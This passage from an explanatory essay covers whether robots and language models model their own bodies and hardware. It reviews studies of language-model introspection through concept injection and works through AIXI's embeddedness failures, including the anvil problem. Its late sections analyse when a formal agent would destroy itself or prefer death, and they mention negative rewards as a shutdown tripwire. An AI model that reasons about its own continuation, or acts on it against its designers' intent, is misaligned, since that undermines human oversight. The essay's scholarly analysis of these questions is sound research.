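Chen and Tan's image-fitted axes matched the pictures well under the tested conditions, so returning "unknown" outside those conditions would not have revealed that the axes were wrong. KnowBody's rule that permanent changes to the body's geometry need independent measurements is more likely to catch this kind of error.

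### When a wrong model is good enough

A rough body model may be accurate enough for some tasks. Chen and Tan's simulated arm completed all 50 trials of picking up a ball and placing it elsewhere with either set of axes. The ball ended up an average of 19 mm from its target with the image-fitted axes and 3 mm with the other set, but the test allowed 40 mm. Some robots work without an explicit body model. π0.5-DROID, a program trained to turn images and instructions directly into movements, put the duck in the box in 19 of 20 attempts on the same type of task as KnowBody's.

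This argument holds when somebody has set the task and its tolerance in advance, or when the robot can watch its hand and correct its movement. It is much weaker when the task changes. Errors in the axes that hardly mattered for moving a ball reduced the distance the four-legged robot walked from 250 to 152 mm, and made it tilt by up to 12° instead of 1°. π0.5-DROID failed all 20 attempts at writing and all 20 at pouring.

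Success at a task doesn't show how close the robot came to failing, either. In the ball trials, the researchers corrected for how far the ball usually rolled after release. Without that correction, the average miss with the image-fitted axes rose to 32 mm, and one of the 50 trials failed. A robot that recorded only whether each trial succeeded would have had no warning of this from the 50 corrected trials. Likewise, an arm that sorts parts in a cool workshop can work without a model of its processor's temperature until a hot afternoon slows the processor down.

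## What do language models know about the machines that run them?

Unlike a robot arm, a chatbot can answer questions about the computer that runs it. Chatbots are built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. If somebody asks a chatbot what it is, it may reply that it is a transformer (the network design behind most language models) running on graphics processors in a data centre. This is probably true, but it is poor evidence that the system has a model of its hardware, because it could have produced the same reply without any information from the machine.

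### Four sources of a true answer

A language model has up to four sources of information about itself and the machine that runs it. The first is its training text, which includes many descriptions of language models and data centres. Training on this text sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it responds. The second is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, in which a company may have stated the model's name. A model that can use tools has a third source, since it can run a command that returns the processor's name or temperature. The fourth is access to internal states, mainly the activations, which are the temporary numbers the network calculates between prompt and answer.

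Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model might accurately say "I am a transformer" because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, most people know that they have a pancreas only because somebody told them.

To find out which source an answer came from, an experimenter can change the machine and keep everything else the same. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) ran small language models on four phones and found that the same model was 42 times slower on one phone than on another. Suppose somebody puts the same weights on a fast phone and a slow one, gives both copies the same prompt, and asks each which phone it is on. If the copies have only training text and the prompt to go on, they must answer "the fast one" with the same probability $p$. The copy on the fast phone is then right with probability $p$ and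 the copy on the slow phone with probability $1-p$, so their average accuracy is

$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

More training text about phones can't raise this figure. To do better than guessing, a copy needs a reading from a tool or some trace of the phone in its own activations.

### Which machine is "its" hardware?

A language model's weights are stored in a file, and thousands of computers can run copies of that file at the same time. A single copy may also need several machines. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) explains that engineers can split a model across devices, and that they may load it with 8 bits per number even if its developers trained and released it with 16.

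The answer to "what is your hardware?" depends on what "you" means. If it means the weights, there is no single machine. If it means one conversation, the hardware is whatever machines are computing the current reply, and these may change between messages as the service balances its load. If it means an assistant with its tools, stored notes and control software, the hardware also includes the computer that runs the tools.

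This makes tool readings less reliable than they look. A coding assistant whose network runs in a data centre might run a command on the user's laptop, read that the machine has 16 GB of memory, and report this as its own memory. The two-box test would reveal the mistake. If the assistant works on hard problems at irregular times, the data-centre machine's power draw should rise and fall with its work, while the laptop's should hardly change.

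A language model also depends on its hardware in a different way. If somebody unplugs a server in the middle of a reply, that reply stops, but the service can send the text so far to another server with the same weights and continue from there. The conversation needs a suitable machine, but not that particular one. A copy that runs only on a phone does depend on that phone. A model could explain this from its training text, so the explanation would not show that the model takes these facts into account when it plans.

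### A language model in a wheeled robot

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could work out what sort of body it had. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which takes in images as well as text, and a Mecabot Pro, a wheeled robot about 54 cm long, 58 cm wide and 23 cm high.

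The robot explored its surroundings for three and a half minutes. The model received its position, orientation, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, a camera image, and a summary of its previous guesses. At each step it had to guess what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge, scoring each guess from 0 to 5 against written criteria.

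The model first guessed that it was a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. Its identity scores soon settled at around 4, as a 5 required naming the exact make of robot. By step 559 it described itself as a mobile indoor robot that used proximity sensors to avoid obstacles. Its average scores over the whole run were 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings.

The score for size shows how lenient the criteria were. On average, the model guessed that it was 24 cm long, 34 cm wide and 34 cm high. The guessed length is less than half the true figure, the height is 50% too large, and the volume is about 40% of the real body's. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say they scored the estimates for plausibility, not accuracy. Researchers hold the learned body models to a much stricter standard, judging them in millimetres.

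The researchers then removed one input at a time. Without the camera, the average identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often called itself an inspection drone holding a fixed position. Without the summary of earlier guesses, the scores swung between 0 and 5 from one step to the next. Removing any other single sensor made little difference, probably because the remaining ones supplied much the same information.

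The researchers tried not to reveal the answer in their prompt, which called the sensors "sources of information" and described the laser scanner's output as "proximity to obstacles". But these labels still showed what each reading measured, and few things other than robots receive their speed in metres per second along with distances to obstacles in eight directions. The paper also explains the identity field with the examples "a robot, a car or a human being". If the model's instructions included these examples, they contained the right answer. Even the wrong guesses, the sensing unit and the drone, were machines. The prompt had already suggested that the model was a machine, and the camera and the earlier guesses seem to have helped it identify which kind.

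The experiment also involves little that concerns a self. A separate navigation program chose the robot's movements, so Gemini couldn't compare its own commands with what followed, as Nico's program and Stoytchev's relied on doing. Gemini also didn't have to pick its body out from others, a task on which vision-language models did much worse than a trained program. One control would be to give the model the same readings and ask what sort of thing had recorded them. If it did equally well, the experiment would show that Gemini can identify a robot from its data, which is useful but isn't self-recognition.

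The paper reports 657 observations, but a run of three and a half minutes at the stated rate of one a second would give only about 210. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that the system has to recognise what it is before it can interpret its movement. But one judge scored all four parts of each answer, so correlations between the scores are weak evidence about which ability comes first.

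The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini knows anything about the computer that runs it. The robot sent its readings to Gemini over the internet, so the model that described itself as a small wheeled robot was running on Google's servers.

### Knowing what an observer can't

Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether a model can report on its own activations or other internal states. The central idea is privileged access, meaning that a system has information about its internal state that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues give the example of hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

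A fair test therefore needs to compare the model with an outside observer. If a model answers 90% of questions about itself correctly, and a second model that has read the same text does equally well, the first has shown no advantage from being the system the questions are about.

Binder and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. A model predicted itself better than an equally informed outsider did, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). Singh and colleagues add that the ability came from special training and that, as Binder and colleagues themselves noted, the model may simply have simulated its own response. A person can likewise predict how they would answer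 an offer of tea by imagining the offer and noticing what comes to mind.

A model that simulates itself can predict its own behaviour better than outsiders can because it has the right weights. A copy of those weights on a different kind of processor could make the same predictions. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can have privileged information about its behaviour, but not that it has any information about its hardware.

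### Guessing the temperature

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) tested something closer to a machine setting. When a language model writes, it gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$. Sampling software then turns the scores into probabilities, using a number $T$ called the temperature:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring word has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text. This temperature has nothing to do with heat. In Comsa and Shanahan's example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified whether its temperature was high or low.

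Aoki and colleagues describe a reply by Song and colleagues (2025), who varied the kind of sentence they asked for as well as the temperature. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature as accurately as the first model.

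This outcome isn't surprising, because the sampling software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores. The temperature affects the network only through the choice of words, which an observer can also read. In principle, the model might still have an advantage, because it could check whether it had given low scores to the words in the sentence. A run of low-scoring words would suggest a high temperature. Song and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested didn't do this.

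### Planting a concept

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, avoided the problem of visible clues by changing a model's activations directly. To create an "all caps" signal, he recorded the activations produced by a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those produced by a control prompt. The difference is a list of numbers $v$. While the model processed a new prompt with nothing in capitals, he added a multiple of this list to the activations $h$ at one layer of the network:

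$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way and asked whether the model detected one.

In the published example, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything about shouting, so it couldn't have worked this out by reading its own reply. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed.

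He sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The description must be accurate.
- It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed.
- The influence must be internal, so the model can't just read its own earlier output and draw a conclusion.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state. A signal that merely pushes a model towards the word "love" might make it say "I am thinking about love", with nothing in the network registering the thought until the word came out.

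Injection is a strong test of grounding because the experimenter controls the state. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the last criterion. He also warns that the rest of a model's report may be invented. For example, the experiment could not confirm Opus 4.1's added claim that the shouting thought seemed "overly intense".

In another experiment, the researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", at the start of the model's reply. When they asked about it afterwards, the model answered that the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

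### Detecting something odd

Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests privileged access, because the injected numbers appear nowhere in the text, but they question what the model detects. In Lindsey's main test, something unusual was happening in every trial with an injection, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would pass.

They therefore added trials with no injection but a strange prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. On the original trials, with only "injection" and "no injection" to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B resembled Claude in detecting a fair number of injections and raising very few false alarms. Taken at face value, these results would make Llama substantially better at introspection than the Claude model that Lindsey tested. But both models also labelled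 many of the strange prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B did reasonably well on the two-answer test but failed the three-answer one. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported an injection.

Other evidence for introspection is even weaker. In one type of experiment, researchers sort sentences into groups according to a model's own activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. In one such study, researchers asked models questions such as what the capital of France is, and gave them false evidence that it was Rome. Each model had to predict which of three groups its internal conflict between the two answers fell into. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained simple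 classifiers whose only input was two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These scored 50% to 57%, so the models' performance was no evidence that they had access to their activations.

Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish strong introspection, in which a model represents its own representations, but they don't claim that models lack it. They ask for evidence about the mechanism, since a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large would also detect many injections.

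Lederman and Mahowald (2026) are more favourable in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, but they agree that models detect less than their answers suggest. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false alarm rates of several per cent could have gone unnoticed.

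The models were much worse at naming the concept, and neither named it correctly more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75% of cases. If the model had partial access to what was injected, its mistakes should have been related to the concept, such as "cat" for "dog". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

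Their control questions give a reason to be cautious about models' reports of their own bodies. At one setting, they asked Qwen whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and it said yes 29% of the time. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections more often than it said yes to either question at that setting, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't seem to explain all of those reports. But if a model can say it feels hands under interference, it could just as easily say that its processor is overheating.

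Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their activations as well as report on them. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and to maximise a score, which it received after each of 50 repetitions. The score came from a classifier that read the model's activations and estimated, for example, how positive they were. Nothing in the conversation revealed how the score was produced. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in 45 of 120 comparisons across Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B. That is more than chance would produce, but the effects were all less than half a standard deviation. The results also varied between models, with 19 of 30 comparisons significant for the smaller Qwen model and only 6 of 30 for the larger one. In the sentiment test, the activations became more positive on average even when the scores were random.

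### Finding the mechanism

Two studies from September and October 2026 looked inside networks for the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues had asked for. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers read its answer from the scores for the first word of its reply, so it couldn't use its own writing as a clue and no second model had to interpret the answer.

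Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3 4B found the right position in 54% of trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. These figures overstate how well the models could do with an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common with some labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. When the researchers injected random numbers of the same overall size, accuracy was below 10%, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the results.

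Zou and colleagues traced the answers to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Thirty-two "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers showed this by combining the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at, say, word 3 with the router heads' output from a run with an injection at word 7. The models reported the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

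The result shows that the model's report depends on specific mechanisms that read the altered activations. It doesn't settle the dispute with Singh and colleagues, which is partly about definitions. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria, while Singh and colleagues require a representation of the model's own states that is separate from ordinary processing. Either ability might help a model learn about its hardware. If a faulty memory chip corrupted its activations, the model might detect that something was wrong, but this wouldn't show that a chip was responsible.

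Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a more natural kind of self-report. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five features of some product. A character choosing a washing machine might give noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40, with each feature measured from 0 to 1. A quiet, expensive machine with a noise of 0.2 and a price of 0.9 then scores

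$$-100 \times 0.2 - 40 \times 0.9 = -56,$$

and a loud, cheap one with a noise of 0.6 and a price of 0.1 scores −64, so the character prefers the quiet one. The training showed the model only the choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state how heavily it weighted each feature.

After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it stated. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences, though nobody had trained it to. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or fewer didn't develop this ability when the researchers trained every layer.

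Atkinson and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same new character, but one reported on itself accurately and the other did not. Choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts in the accurate models (average similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). This suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't tell from this measure whether any single model's report is trustworthy.

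None of these introspection studies used the strongest models of late 2026. More capable models may do better, since Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested.

### Precision, processor and speed

The studies of activations and preferences leave the hardware question almost untouched, because activations contain very little information about the hardware. If $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the text so far and $r$ for the way the machine rounds its numbers, a working machine produces activations

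$$h = f(w, x, r).$$

The processor's temperature, speed and power supply don't appear in this formula. Two machines that round the same way produce the same activations for the same text, so even perfect access to its activations wouldn't allow a model to identify which of the two it was running on.

Rounding is the exception. To save memory, engineers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Across billions of weights, such changes alter the activations and sometimes the answers. The type of processor can matter too, because chips support different number formats. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) uses these differences to try to identify a model's number format and graphics processor from outside. To the extent that an outsider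 can do this from a model's answers, the information isn't something only the model could know.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), named after the condition seen in some stroke patients, directly tests whether a model can detect a fact about how a machine is running it. The model is prompted to judge whether the weights producing its answer are quantized, or to choose the precision that best describes its "present computation".

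A model that correctly states its numerical precision hasn't necessarily detected it. It could answer "4 bits" every time because its training text mentions many 4-bit models, and it would be right whenever it ran at 4 bits. The experimenter has to run the same model at several precisions with the same prompt and check whether the answers change to match. If they do, a second model should also try to guess the precision from the answers, because lower precision may make the writing noticeably clumsier.

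Comparable tests of whether a model can infer its processor or its speed are hard to find and may not exist. A model probably can't infer its speed from the text it processes. Before each word, the network receives the text so far, which contains no record of how long the previous word took, whether the model writes 42 words a second on one phone or one word a second on another. The model could time itself if it had a clock, but it would be relying on a tool reading, as it would with the transistor scanner from the debate about AIXI.

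## Why can AIXI not represent itself?

The transistor scanner in the debate about AIXI would show the agent its own hardware. Whether this would help depends on what the agent can do with the readings, which we can check against AIXI's short definition. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines Ray Solomonoff's older method of prediction, which gives more probability to simpler explanations, with decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected result. Nobody can run AIXI, but it is a useful test case because any fault that remains with unlimited computing power must come from how the problem is set up.

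### Simple worlds first

For AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that takes in the agent's actions and gives probabilities for its percepts. AIXI starts with all such environments at once and weights each by its simplicity:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\nu$ is one possible environment and $\mathcal M$ is AIXI's hypothesis class. The subscript $1{:}t$ means steps 1 to $t$, so $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces these percepts if the agent takes these actions. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a fixed reference computer, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The total, $\xi$, is the probability that AIXI assigns to the percepts.

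Suppose AIXI has two buttons, red and blue, and considers only two possible environments. In the first, which a 10-bit program describes, the red button earns one point per press and the blue button earns nothing. In the second, which a 12-bit program describes, only the blue button earns points. The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives the first environment a probability of 80% and the second 20%. If it presses red and gets nothing, it rules out the first environment, and the probability of the second rises to 100%.

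To choose an action, AIXI works out how much reward it can expect. The value of a history $h$ is

$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[r+V(hae)\bigr],$$

where $a$ is an action the agent could take next, $e$ is a percept that could follow, and $r$ is the reward in that percept. The term $\xi(e\mid ha)$ is the probability of the percept after that history and action. $V(hae)$ is the value of the longer history that would result, and it is zero after some final step, called the horizon. AIXI takes the action that gives the maximum. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same rule, except that they give less weight to later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed step.

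With two presses left, starting with red is worth an average of 1.8 points, because AIXI has an 80% chance of scoring twice and a 20% chance of scoring nothing, learning that blue pays, and then scoring once. Starting with blue is worth an average of 1.2 points, so AIXI presses red. Both values account for what AIXI will learn from the first press.

These formulas leave the agent out of its own model in three ways. Every hypothesis takes the agent's actions as external input, no hypothesis can compute what the agent will choose, and the planning rule assumes that the agent will choose well. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others.

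### Actions with no cause

The environment $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ assigns probabilities only to the percepts $e$. The actions $a$ are inputs, and no hypothesis in the class assigns them a probability or explains where they came from.

Suppose an environment program includes a perfect simulation of the box under the arm's table, and the simulation correctly predicts 100 of the arm's left-or-right choices in a row. These predictions don't raise the program's probability, because AIXI gives every program the actions as input and tests it on the percepts alone. The simulation only makes the program longer, and so less probable. If AIXI also had to predict its actions, the 100 correct predictions would be overwhelming evidence for the program, because a program that treated each choice as a coin toss would give the whole series a probability of $2^{-100}$.

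The simulation can still help predict percepts. If there is a thermometer in the box, a program that models how the box heats up will predict its readings better, and AIXI will come to favour it. AIXI can therefore acquire a model of its hardware, and of its body, but not the hypothesis that the box produces its choices. A camera won't help, because "the arm moves as the action directs" already explains what the camera shows.

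*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Here the term means that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. The assumption that an agent stands outside its environment, as Alexei does with his video game, is called a Cartesian boundary.

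### Too hard for its own hypotheses

An environment that contained AIXI's own computer would have to compute AIXI's next action, since what happened next would depend on that action. No environment in AIXI's class can do this, because choosing actions as AIXI does is computationally harder than predicting.

The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never go down. In the simplest case, with one step left and no negative rewards, AIXI's estimates of each action's value also never go down. After an hour of computing, the program might have shown that red is worth at least 0.61 and blue at least 0.58. An hour later, blue's estimate might have risen to 0.64, and red's might then overtake it again. If one action is better, its estimate will eventually take the lead for good, but the program can never confirm that this has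 happened. If the two actions are exactly equal, the lead might keep changing forever. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI "only limit-computable" for this sort of reason, and describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Finding a nearly best action is easier than finding the best one, and Wyeth and Hutter note that the exact problem may belong to a still higher level of difficulty.

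AIXI's hypotheses therefore do not include any world that contains AIXI, so the guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge on the truth does not apply. Researchers have fixed this by giving the agent and its hypotheses access to a shared device called a reflective oracle.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has a similar difficulty. It picks its actions by searching through programs of at most $l$ bits, each of which may run for at most $t$ steps per move. According to Hutter, this takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per move. If $l$ is 20 and $t$ is 1,000, that is about a billion steps, so a program limited to 1,000 steps can't reproduce the result by running the same search. The gap is much larger if $l$ is 1,000, or 125 bytes of code, because $2^l$ is then more than $10^{300}$. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises with it.

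In *The Problem with AIXI*, the critic says that AIXItl is too big to be in its own hypothesis space. "Too big" here refers to running time. A program that tries every short program can itself be quite short, so length alone would not exclude AIXItl.

It is less clear how much harm this does. The defender in the dialogue points out that mathematicians reason about uncomputable things all the time, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complicated as one. As with the arm and its plug, the most important fact is that no more actions follow once the box is smashed, and representing this takes very little computation. The critic replies that it is not enough for the class to contain a program that represents this fact. AIXI would also have to favour that program over its rivals, and it weights programs only by how short they are and how well they predict percepts. The defender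 seems right that AIXI doesn't need an exact simulation of itself, but the critic also seems right that what matters is how much weight AIXI gives to such a program.

### A planner that always chooses well

The formula for $V(h)$ contains $V(hae)$, which contains another maximum, and so on up to the horizon. In this calculation, the agent picks the best available action at every future step, given everything it has seen by then. No evidence can remove the maximum, because it is part of the planning rule, not of any hypothesis.

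A chess program plans in much the same way, assuming that it will find a good reply at each later move. This assumption is safe because moves on the board can't affect the computer running the program, but a robot's moves can. Suppose a robot arm has 100 steps left. At each step it can press one of four buttons, only one of which gives a point, and its program can identify that button. The arm could also start by grabbing a part worth 5 points, but this would knock the computer and scramble the program, which would then press buttons at random.

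If AIXI's hypotheses describe the buttons correctly, the rule assigns $5+100=105$ points to grabbing the part and 100 to leaving it alone. But the real average after grabbing it would be $5+25=30$. AIXI could represent the loss indirectly, with a hypothesis in which the buttons stop responding properly to its actions after a knock. That hypothesis describes a faulty connection to the world, and the agent in it still chooses perfectly. Some researchers think careful tampering could teach AIXI hypotheses of this kind.

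Bensinger's critic describes the same fault in terms of memory. AIXI always predicts that its future actions will result from updating on the memories it has now, no matter how badly something might damage the device that stores them. Unlimited computing power doesn't change this, and a simple planner with only ten hypotheses would have the fault too.

### The anvil

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads. He reasoned that they cannot conceive of an outside event changing how they compute, so they have no reason to rule out dropping the anvil. Some of their many hypotheses predict a reward for doing so, and they will eventually test one. This worry is known as the anvil problem.

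AIXI runs an experiment only if it expects to gain more reward than it gives up. Suppose an arm has 10,000 steps left and earns one point per step by ordinary work. Dropping the anvil on its box would take one step, and so lose one point. If AIXI gives a 1% probability to a bonus of 1,000 points for dropping it, the expected net gain is $10-1=9$ points, so AIXI drops the anvil.

Now suppose AIXI also gives a 1% probability to receiving nothing more after the anvil lands. This lowers its expected score by about 100 points, which makes the experiment a very bad idea. A probability of death above about one in 1,100 would deter AIXI. So even with its faulty planning rule, AIXI could behave sensibly if it gave death enough probability.

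### Twenty extra bits

In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger argued that AIXI would never learn that an anvil could end its percepts. AIXI looks for the shortest program that accounts for its percepts so far. It was receiving percepts throughout that time, so a rule for when they stop has never helped it predict anything. Bensinger's critic says that for any program that ends the percepts at the anvil, a shorter one fits the past equally well and continues them.

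Take two programs that predict every past percept equally well. One has a length of $n$ bits, and in it the percepts continue after the anvil falls. The other is the same program with an added instruction to stop when the anvil hits the box, which takes 20 bits. Before AIXI sees anything, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{2^{-(n+20)}}{2^{-n}} = 2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

While the box is undamaged, the two programs give the percepts the same probabilities, so Bayesian updating leaves the ratio between them at about one in a million. At ten percepts a second, the agent receives 315 million percepts a year, and none of them changes the ratio. By the time the percepts would differ, there is no agent left to update. For the arm with 10,000 steps left, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything lowers the expected reward by a hundredth of a point.

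The defender in the dialogue tries several patches. One adds a third symbol, "DEATH", to the programs' 0 and 1, and removes every program that predicts anything else after it. The critic answers that a program that switches from printing 0s and 1s to printing DEATH forever is still longer than one that goes on printing 0s and 1s. Another patch deletes the hypotheses in which good rewards follow the signs of imminent death. That would work, but somebody would have to list in advance every picture a camera might show just before a fatal accident.

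A third suggestion is that AIXI's horizon is already something like death, because AIXI gives no weight to anything that happens after it. But the programmers set the horizon in advance, and an anvil can fall on AIXI long before the horizon is reached.

The defender's best example is the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A simple program might well continue it with 2 and then zeros forever, so Solomonoff's method can expect a stream to fall to zero and stay there. The critic replies that, unlike this sequence, an agent's experience up to the edge of a cliff is a long series of rises and falls in which every run of zeros has eventually ended.

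That reply is fair for programs that only extend patterns in the percepts, but weaker for a program that simulates the workshop. Such a program also needs a rule for which part of the simulation to copy out as the percept. If the rule copies the signal arriving at the box's input socket, crushing the box turns the percept into a string of zeros, with no added instruction. If it copies the picture at the camera, which hangs above the table, the pictures continue after the box is crushed. Both rules fit the past equally well, and it isn't obvious that the second is 20 bits shorter, or shorter at all. The prospect of endless zeros with no reward would deter AIXI as effectively as the prospect of death.

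The choice of reference computer matters too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates a theorem that changing this computer changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant. Over a long run of predictions, the data eventually outweigh that constant. But no data arrive that could outweigh the 20 bits, and the constant could easily be larger than 20. On a machine with a short code for "stop when something crushes the box", the program that ends might be the likelier one from the start.

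The penalty also counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument. A program in which the anvil brings a bonus of 1,000 points has an instruction that nothing in the past supports, just like the program that stops. If that instruction also takes 20 bits, the bonus is worth about a thousandth of a point, and AIXI won't give up a whole point to look for it. AIXI is therefore in more danger from a fatal action that brings a familiar reward than from dropping the anvil to see what happens. If a part worth 5 points is holding up the anvil, AIXI has good evidence for the 5 points and hardly any for the danger, so it will take the part.

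### Death as missing probability

The dialogue treats halting programs as something that AIXI's designers would have to add, but the class contains something very similar already. Some programs produce a number of percepts and then run for ever without producing another. No general method can identify all of these in advance, because of the halting problem, so the class has to include them. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. The shortfall is

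$$L(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha).$$

If AIXI gives a probability of 0.6 to a click, 0.3 to silence and 0 to anything else, the probabilities sum to only 0.9. Martin and colleagues propose reading the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to respond to, so the agent takes no further action.

They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a state with zero reward forever. The sum in the formula for $V(h)$ runs only over percepts that arrive, so a missing percept adds nothing. Zero is also the value the arm should assign to its future once somebody has unplugged it. The result shows that an agent can take death into account without an explicit symbol for it.

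Martin and colleagues note, citing a proof by Leike and Hutter, that how the rule treats an early death depends on how it is written. An older form counts rewards only in histories that last until the horizon. Suppose an action gives 10 points at once and leaves a 50% chance of death before a final step that gives nothing. The action is worth 10 points under the rule given above but only 5 under the older form, which leaves out the points already earned if the agent dies.

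Because death is always worth zero, subtracting one point from every reward can reverse whether the agent prefers to live or die, though in ordinary reinforcement learning it does not change which policy is best. An agent that expects 0.7 points a step for 100 steps compares 70 with zero and avoids dying. After the subtraction, it compares −30 with zero and prefers to die.

Martin and colleagues prove both results for immediate, certain death. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is sure to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard.

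However, the proofs are about an agent that knows its true environment from the start. They show what AIXI would do if it knew that the anvil was fatal, but not that it could find this out. Missing probability also does not answer Bensinger's argument about length. It includes death in the hypothesis class with a nonzero probability, but a program that gets stuck when the anvil falls may still need the 20 extra bits.

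### What an agent learns by surviving

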